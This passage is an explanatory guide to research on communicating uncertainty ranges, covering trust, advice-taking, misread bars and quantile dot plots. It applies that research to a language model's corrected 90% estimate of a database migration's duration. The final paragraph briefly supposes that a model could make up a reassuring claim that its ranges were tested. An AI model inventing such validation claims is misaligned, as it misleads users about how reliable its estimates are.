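A range also lets people check their own guess. Gaertig and Simmons compared participants whose first guess fell inside the adviser's range with those whose guess fell outside it. In the survey experiment, among people whose guess was outside the 95% range, the share who took the advice rose from 36% without a range to 46% with one. Among people whose guess was inside, it fell from 32% to 28%, a drop that could be due to chance. For COVID-19 deaths, the range raised the weight people gave the advice from 0.49 to 0.56 when their guess was outside it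 and lowered the weight from 0.43 to 0.37 when their guess was inside.

Readers may keep their own guess when a range includes it and drop it when the range excludes it. For example, a colleague who expects the migration to take 40 days may keep that guess after seeing "13 to 45 days" but has a reason to drop it after seeing "20 to 30 days". Gaertig and Simmons looked for this pattern after the fact, but it was strong in most of their experiments. It means that the average effect of a range depends on how far readers' own guesses are from the estimate.

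### Trust in the number and in its source

Studies that ask people directly about trust have found that showing a range lowers it slightly or not at all. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 participants. In the first, people read about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, some also saw a numeric range, and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows their average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

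| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the first four experiments, a numeric range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had practically no effect on trust in the source. The vague statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. The fifth experiment used a live article on the BBC News website, which gave some readers an unemployment rate of 3.9% and others the same rate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range thought the figure was a little less certain, but they didn't trust it or the statisticians significantly less.

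*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using the share of older COVID-19 patients who needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% to the estimate of 17% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7 and did not significantly change trust in its source. In a second experiment, with 2,309 people in the UK, adding a range did not significantly change either kind of trust, whether the figure was the current number of deaths or a forecast for the following week.

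Studies of climate and weather forecasts have had more positive results. Gaertig and Simmons report that in Joslyn and LeClerc's *Climate Projections and Uncertainty Communication* (2016), people trusted projections of temperature and sea level more when they came with a 90% range, and that the pair's 2012 research had similar results. In the 2016 paper, Joslyn and LeClerc suggest that without ranges, differences between scientists' projections can look like disagreement about whether the climate is changing at all. In *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (2011), LeClerc and Joslyn suggest the simpler reason that a forecast seems more correct if the actual weather falls inside its range.

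But Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in a group of studies on health risks, 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

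The small loss of trust and the small gain in advice-following are compatible. Someone can consider a number less certain when it comes with a range and still abandon their own guess because it falls outside that range. People in the surveys on unemployment and COVID-19 didn't make a guess first, so the surveys couldn't detect this effect. For the manager, the practical result is much the same either way, because a numeric range reduces trust only slightly at worst.

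### Whether people decide better

Trust and use matter only if they lead to better decisions. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) turned real weather problems into laboratory tasks and found that non-experts consistently made better decisions when forecasts included an estimate of uncertainty. The best way to express that uncertainty depended on the situation.

Many such problems involve paying for a precaution that may turn out to be unnecessary. If the precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, it is worth buying when

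probability of the bad outcome > *C*/*L*.

Suppose the firm can pay $2,000 for an extension that keeps its old database running after day 30, and would lose $20,000 if the migration ran past that day without it. The extension is worth buying if the chance of running late is above 10%. An estimate of "about 25 days" doesn't give that chance. With a calibrated central 90% range of 20 to 30 days, the chance of running late is 5%, so the manager shouldn't buy the extension. With a range of 13 to 45 days, the chance is about 28% if the duration is lognormal, so the manager should buy it.

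### Gig drivers and a scheduling tool

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and had low stakes. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) instead gave a scheduling tool to 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash. For seven working days, the tool recommended hours to work and estimated what they would earn. The estimates were averages of past earnings in the same city, not the output of a language model.

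Each driver saw one of four designs. The first showed a single estimate for each hour and for the week, and the second replaced the weekly total with daily totals. The third added a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, based on the 10% and 90% quantiles of past earnings. The fourth showed the same ranges but changed "it is estimated that you will earn" to a statement about what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average.

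The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 5 and how often drivers used the tool at least as much as before. The last three columns are adjusted for how drivers' earnings compared with the estimates.

| Design | Trust before use | Trust during the week | Trust afterwards | Continued use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimates | 3.34 | 3.16 | 3.59 | 32% |
| Single estimates, daily totals | 3.63 | 3.08 | 3.27 | 60% |
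| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 50% |
| Ranges, cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 3.21 | 59% |

Ranges raised trust at first, but this advantage had disappeared by the end. Cautious wording seemed to cancel the advantage from the start, yet drivers who saw that wording kept using the tool more than those who saw single estimates.

With about 13 drivers per design, much of this could be chance. Each column allows six comparisons between designs, so a standard correction would require a *p*-value below 0.008, but the lowest in any column is 0.018. The measure of continued use counts drivers who skipped the next day's survey as having stopped, and 18 of the 51 drivers left the study early, so it may reflect interest in the study as much as reliance on the tool.

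Interviews suggest another reason for the mixed results. Of the four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges, three liked them but tended to look at the optimistic figure instead of the average. Two found the pessimistic figure too low to believe, and one of them lost trust in the tool because of it. The range was based on many drivers' earnings, so the low figure may have reflected drivers who work less efficiently. An experienced driver needs a range for their own earnings, which could be narrower and higher.

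### When the range is too narrow

Gaertig and Simmons took most of their ranges from past results, betting odds or published forecasts, so the stated probabilities were reasonable. But language models' 90% ranges often contain the truth only 60% to 80% of the time. If adding a range makes people follow advice more, whether or not the range is well calibrated, then a range that is too narrow can do harm.

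Two of the 12 experiments come close to testing this. In the one with survey answers, Gaertig and Simmons made the adviser's best guess either exactly right or too high or too low by 5 or 11 points. The 95% ranges extended only 7 to 10 points on each side, so they missed the truth whenever the guess was off by 11. If all five versions were equally common, the "95%" ranges contained the truth 60% of the time. The ranges still made participants 6 percentage points more likely to take the advice.

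In one of the baseball experiments, the best guesses given as advice were random and less accurate than participants' own predictions. Adding a range still raised the share of participants who followed the advice from 31% to 35%, though those it persuaded would usually have predicted more accurately on their own.

These experiments don't show how much the width itself matters. The 75% and 95% ranges for the survey answers were about equally persuasive, but they differed in stated probability as well as width. For language models, the most important test would show some people a narrow range and others a wide one around the same estimate, both labelled "90%". None of the studies described here did that, and none used ranges written by a language model.

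Van der Bles and colleagues varied the width of ranges that had no stated probability. They halved and doubled the range for UK unemployment and, for other participants, made the vague statement weaker or stronger to match. The size of the uncertainty did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was, though the result was close to the usual threshold for significance. People trusted the number slightly more when the uncertainty was small. Readers who see only one range may not know whether it is wide or narrow for its subject.

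A narrow range also excludes more readers' own guesses, and ranges persuade those readers most. In the survey experiment, 81% of first guesses fell outside the 75% range and 69% fell outside the 95% range. The narrower range moved the people outside it slightly less, so the two effects roughly cancelled. But a range that is too narrow will also exclude some correct guesses. The migration took 40 days, as the colleague had expected, but seeing "20 to 30 days, 90% sure" would have given the colleague good reason to abandon that guess.

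Ranges that are too narrow can distort decisions such as whether to pay for the $2,000 extension. If the model's "90%" ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time and miss equally often on each side, the chance of running past day 30 is 20%, not 5%. A manager who trusts the label skips the extension and saves $2,000, but takes on an expected loss of $4,000. With only a single estimate, the manager might have asked how late such projects usually run.

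### Whether a track record helps

In three of the baseball experiments, Gaertig and Simmons showed some participants the adviser's predictions for 15 recent games next to the actual results. This record included ranges for participants who would see ranges later. Seeing the record lowered the share of participants who followed the advice by about 5 percentage points in one experiment and 4 in another. It raised the share by 9 points in the third, perhaps because those participants had no other information about how many hits to expect. The record did not significantly change the effect of adding a range in any of the three experiments.

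Someone who counts the misses over fifteen games can tell when ranges are far too narrow, because calibrated 90% ranges should miss one or two results, while ranges with 60% coverage should miss about six. But participants had to count the misses themselves, from a table meant mainly to show the best guesses. A sentence such as "9 of the last 15 ranges contained the result" would be harder to overlook, though these experiments didn't test one. They also didn't give participants feedback on their own choices, which might have a stronger effect than someone else's past results.

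*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested more explicit help, but with confidence percentages instead of ranges. Participants identified the city in a photo, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Each of the two experiments had 126 participants.

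In the first experiment, people practised on ten photos without being told the correct answers. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. In the second, Li and colleagues told participants beforehand whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and gave them the correct answers during practice. The table compares the results for the overconfident AI.

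| Measure | No help | Warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the overconfidence | 26% | 74% |
| Accepted wrong advice (misuse rate) | 41% | 32% |
| Rejected correct advice (disuse rate) | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy from using the AI | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Participants rejected more wrong advice but also more good advice, so their accuracy hardly changed. They lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before. The warning may have contributed to this, because its example described an AI that is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%, which is twice the actual gap.

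A reader who is told only that a model's ranges are "too narrow" doesn't know how much wider they should be, and may discard a useful estimate of 25 days along with its unreliable bounds. Calibrated confidence worked better than any warning in Li and colleagues' experiments, raising accuracy by 12 points without help and 13 with it. The manager should therefore correct the range before showing it, instead of asking colleagues to adjust the original themselves.

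## Choosing the wording and the graphic

The manager has used past outcomes to correct the model's range, which is now 13 to 45 days, with a best guess of about 25. The manager then has to choose whether to show it as a sentence, a single limit, a bar or a set of dots. These formats suit different decisions, and people misread them in different ways.

### A sentence

> The best guess is 25 working days. There is a 90% chance that the migration will take between 13 and 45 days, and a 10% chance that it will take less or more time than that.

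This is a good default for a chat answer, because most readers only want to know roughly how long the job will take. The main risk is that they remember only the 25.

The sentence should always include the 90%, or readers will have to guess how reliable the range is. Even experts on charts often leave this out. In *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, Correll and Gleicher (2014) looked at four years of papers from a visualisation conference and found 36 that used error bars, the lines that mark a range around a value. The bars had no label in 22 of those papers, and in the rest they stood for six different things, including 80% and 95% confidence intervals.

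A number is also safer than a phrase such as "remote chance". In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) showed 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets charts of people who might belong to an insurgent group. British intelligence agencies use "remote chance" for probabilities of about 5% or less, but the median participant took it to mean 30%. If the manager wrote that there was a "remote chance" of taking more than 45 days, colleagues might prepare for a much bigger risk than the manager meant.

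Other charts in the experiment used darker or thicker lines instead of words and did no better. When the same item appeared twice in a chart, participants gave it the same probability 84% of the time for words, 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness. The words were in English, which wasn't the participants' first language, and Dhami and colleagues didn't test numbers. But the results are a reason not to rely on shading alone to show how likely a duration is.

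The manager could write "nine out of ten" instead of "90%". *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites evidence that counts can help people reason about probabilities. For a range, the manager has to say what is being counted, as in "about nine in ten ranges like this one contain the actual duration". None of the experiments described here compared the two wordings for a range, so either is reasonable.

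The sentence also gives the 10% chance that the value falls outside the range. People sometimes think that a 70% chance of rain means rain over 70% of the area. Joslyn and Savelli (2021) report in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* that such mistakes were less common when the forecast also gave the 30% chance of no rain. Stating both probabilities might help with ranges too, although that experiment didn't test them.

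Without a best guess, readers may assume that the middle of the range, 29 days, is the most likely duration. But the best guess shouldn't be in bold or larger type. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) tested four kinds of chart with and without the average, and warns that emphasising averages can make people overlook the uncertainty.

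The manager should generally round the bounds outward. If the duration is lognormal, rounding the lower bound from 13 days up to 15 lowers the range's coverage from 90% to 85%, while rounding it down to 10 raises coverage to 94%. Decimals such as "13.3 days" make little sense when the correction is based on only 19 projects. They could also mislead, since Teigen notes that people tend to take precise numbers as a sign of expertise and round ones as a sign that an estimate is approximate.

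### A single limit

> There is at least a 90% chance that the migration will take no more than 45 days.

This suits a decision about a deadline, such as when to cancel the old database. However, some colleagues may think 45 days is the expected duration.

The probability can change when a range is restated as an upper limit. If a central 90% range ends at 45 days, the chance of finishing within 45 days is 95%. But the manager's correction doesn't guarantee that misses are split evenly between early and late projects, so "at least 90%" is the safer claim.

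A limit can also influence how readers feel about an estimate. In Teigen's example, "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd, while "less than 200" suggests a disappointing turnout. Similarly, "no more than 45 days" may make the migration sound quick and "at least 13 days" may make it sound slow, though both come from the same range.

A bigger problem is that one limit can't serve every decision. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 408 people, who each made up to 40 decisions about when to go to a bus stop. Participants earned money for time spent on something enjoyable and for reaching their destination early, and lost money for waiting at the stop. After each decision, they learned when the bus had come.

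Each person saw one of ten displays. One gave only the most likely arrival time, and three also gave a sentence with a single limit, such as an 85% chance that the bus would arrive at least 7 minutes from now. By the end, people with 60% or 99% limits were making good decisions, but those with 85% limits did little better than those with no information about uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people may treat 85% as nearly certain. The best level depends on the costs, so they don't conclude that 60% and 99% are better in general.

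Suppose the firm must book the old database for a fixed number of days at $200 a day, and pays $1,000 for each extra day it needs. Booking one more day costs $200 and saves $1,000 if the migration is still running, so it is worthwhile if the chance of needing that day is above 20%. For a lognormal duration, the firm should book about 33 days. A manager who saw only the 45-day limit might book 12 days too many.

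### A bar

```
0         10        20        30        40        50 days
             |-----------●-------------------|
            13          25                  45
              90% range, with best guess
```

Bars make it easy to compare several jobs, for example to see which of five migrations has the least certain duration. In a project plan, however, a colleague could misread a bar from 13 to 45 days as work that starts on day 13 and ends on day 45, because planning charts use bars to show when tasks start and finish.

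People have misread weather forecasts in a similar way. In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013), people saw forecasts of the daytime high and nighttime low, with brackets marking 80% ranges and a prominent key explaining each number. Joslyn and Savelli later reported that 36% of participants still mistook the top of a bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the nighttime low.

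The researchers tried dashed lines, blurred ends, a key inside the forecast and a plus-or-minus sign instead of a bracket, but people kept making the mistake at about the same rate. When they gave the same information as text, without a graphic, 94% of people identified the high and low correctly, and their decisions were as good as with the bracket.

In another experiment, people made the mistake less often after their first forecast, but having the experimenter read the key aloud beforehand made no difference. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question doesn't get that practice, which is a good reason to prefer a sentence in that case.

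If the manager does use a bar, it shouldn't be a solid column from zero to 25 days with an error bar on top. Correll and Gleicher showed 96 people charts of poll results, snowfall forecasts or investment returns, with a red dot marking a possible outcome. With a column and error bar, people thought dots inside the column were likelier than dots the same distance above its top. This bias didn't appear with designs that looked the same above and below the average, such as a strip with fading edges.

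In a second experiment, with 48 people, a number in the text below the chart replaced the red dot. Some participants still saw error bars, while others read the margin of error in the text too. Moving both the dot and the margin of error to the text removed the bias, but the share of sensible predictions fell from 92% to 62%, and people became more confident. This is consistent with the good results for text in the weather experiment, because the text there contained the whole estimate, while here people had to combine numbers in the text with a column in the chart.

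An error bar misleads most when it shows the wrong kind of range. Hofman and colleagues asked people to imagine a contest in which the player who slides a boulder further wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

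Some participants saw 95% prediction intervals, which ran from 70 to 130 metres for the standard boulder. Others saw 95% confidence intervals, only about 2 metres wide, for the average of 1,000 slides. Of the 1,743 people who passed an attention check, roughly half saw captions that described only the range in the chart. The table shows their results.

| Range shown | Average estimate of the chance of winning | Average price people would pay |
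|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval for the average | 86% | 80 Ice Dollars |
| Prediction interval for one slide | 67% | 50 Ice Dollars |
| Correct answer | 57% | 17.5 Ice Dollars |

The correct price applies to someone who cares only about average winnings. Among the rest, whose captions described both kinds of interval, the price gap narrowed to 72 versus 54, so a good caption only partly made up for the wrong chart.

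A second experiment, with 1,830 people, found that drawing the confidence intervals on the wider scale of the other chart helped somewhat. Prediction intervals and animations of individual slides worked better, and the two did not differ significantly in what people would pay or how often they expected to win. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) found in three further experiments that even experts confuse uncertainty about an average with the spread of individual outcomes.

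The manager would cause the same confusion by showing a range for the average of similar migrations, so the label should state that the range is for this one migration.

One range is enough for most purposes. The bar could include a darker section for the 50% range, about 19 to 31 days if the duration is lognormal, to show that values near the middle are more likely. But nested 50% and 95% ranges were among the less effective displays in the bus experiment. The actual duration will fall outside a calibrated 50% range about half the time, and colleagues may call the range wrong when it does. The 50% range also needs its own correction, based on the 10th smallest of the 19 scores instead of the 18th.

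### Twenty dots

| Working days | Each dot is a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| 11–15 | ●● |
| 16–20 | ●●●● |
| 21–25 | ●●●●● |
| 26–30 | ●●● |
| 31–35 | ●●● |
| 36–40 | ● |
| 41–45 | ● |
| 46–50 | |
| 51–55 | ● |

This is a quantile dot plot. To make one with 20 dots, the manager divides the distribution into 20 equally likely parts and puts a dot at the middle quantile of each, from 2.5% to 97.5%. The dots above are based on an assumed lognormal distribution for the duration.

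Dots suit decisions where the important threshold differs between readers or changes over time. Six dots lie beyond day 30, so the chance of running past it is about 30%, well above the 10% at which the $2,000 extension for the old database becomes worthwhile. The same plot also helps with the booking that costs $200 a day. The firm should stop booking at the point where four dots remain, in the row for 31 to 35 days.

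Readers might think the dots are 20 past projects, or that the last dot marks the longest possible duration. A short label can address both mistakes: "Each dot is a 5% chance, and the migration could take longer than the last dot."

In the bus experiment, people who saw 50-dot plots did best. By the final trial, their decisions were worth 97% of the best possible average payoff, 5 percentage points more than the decisions of people who saw no uncertainty (95% interval, 2 to 8 points), and were also more consistent. People who saw curves showing the chance that the bus hadn't yet come did nearly as well. With 20 dots, average payoffs were about the same as with the 99% limit in words, but the quality of decisions varied less. In a pilot with over 80 people, adding the most likely arrival time to the displays made little difference.

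*Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions* also favours showing individual outcomes. People who saw summary plots greatly overestimated probabilities, while those who saw many possible outcomes drawn as separate lines had the smallest errors. But graphics don't always help. Joslyn and Savelli describe a study of shipping decisions in which people made similar choices whether they saw one of three kinds of chart or a numerical statement about ice thickness.

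The bus results may also overstate how much dots would help the manager's colleagues. Participants had dozens of chances to learn from their mistakes, and the simulated buses arrived according to exactly the probabilities shown. A language model's probabilities can be badly wrong, and the manager's correction adjusts only the ends of the 90% range, so the positions of the dots inside it still depend on the assumed shape. Dots are therefore most useful when people use the tool regularly and someone has tested its whole distribution against outcomes.

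### What to state beside the numbers

Whatever the format, readers need to know what the range covers, what it assumes and whether anyone has checked its probability against outcomes. Beside the sentence about the migration, a chat answer could add:

> This range is for this one migration, not for the average migration. It is in working days, from 11 January, when work starts, to the first day staff use only the new database, and it includes testing and supplier delays. We assume that only the 40,000 customer records have to move. We widened the model's original range using 19 finished projects, but have not yet tested the corrected ranges on new projects.

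The assumptions stated with the range should match the projects used for the correction. If some of those 19 projects had late suppliers, the range already allows for them, and adding "assuming no supplier delays" would change what the 90% means. An assumption is useful when it helps colleagues recognize that the range is out of date. For example, if the firm decides to move its invoices as well, they know to ask for a new range.

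The sentence "18 of 19 past projects fell within the corrected range" would mislead readers if the manager presented it as a test result. The manager chose the correction so that the range would contain 18 of the 19, so the count would be the same however bad the model was. Only projects that weren't used to choose the correction can test it. After ten of those, the manager could write, for example, "the last ten ranges contained the actual duration eight times", which also shows readers how little evidence there is.

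If nobody has corrected or tested the range, the answer should include a statement such as "The 90% is the model's own estimate, and nobody has compared its ranges with actual outcomes." The software around the model should add this statement from its records, because the model may not have information about whether its ranges were tested and could make up a reassuring statement.
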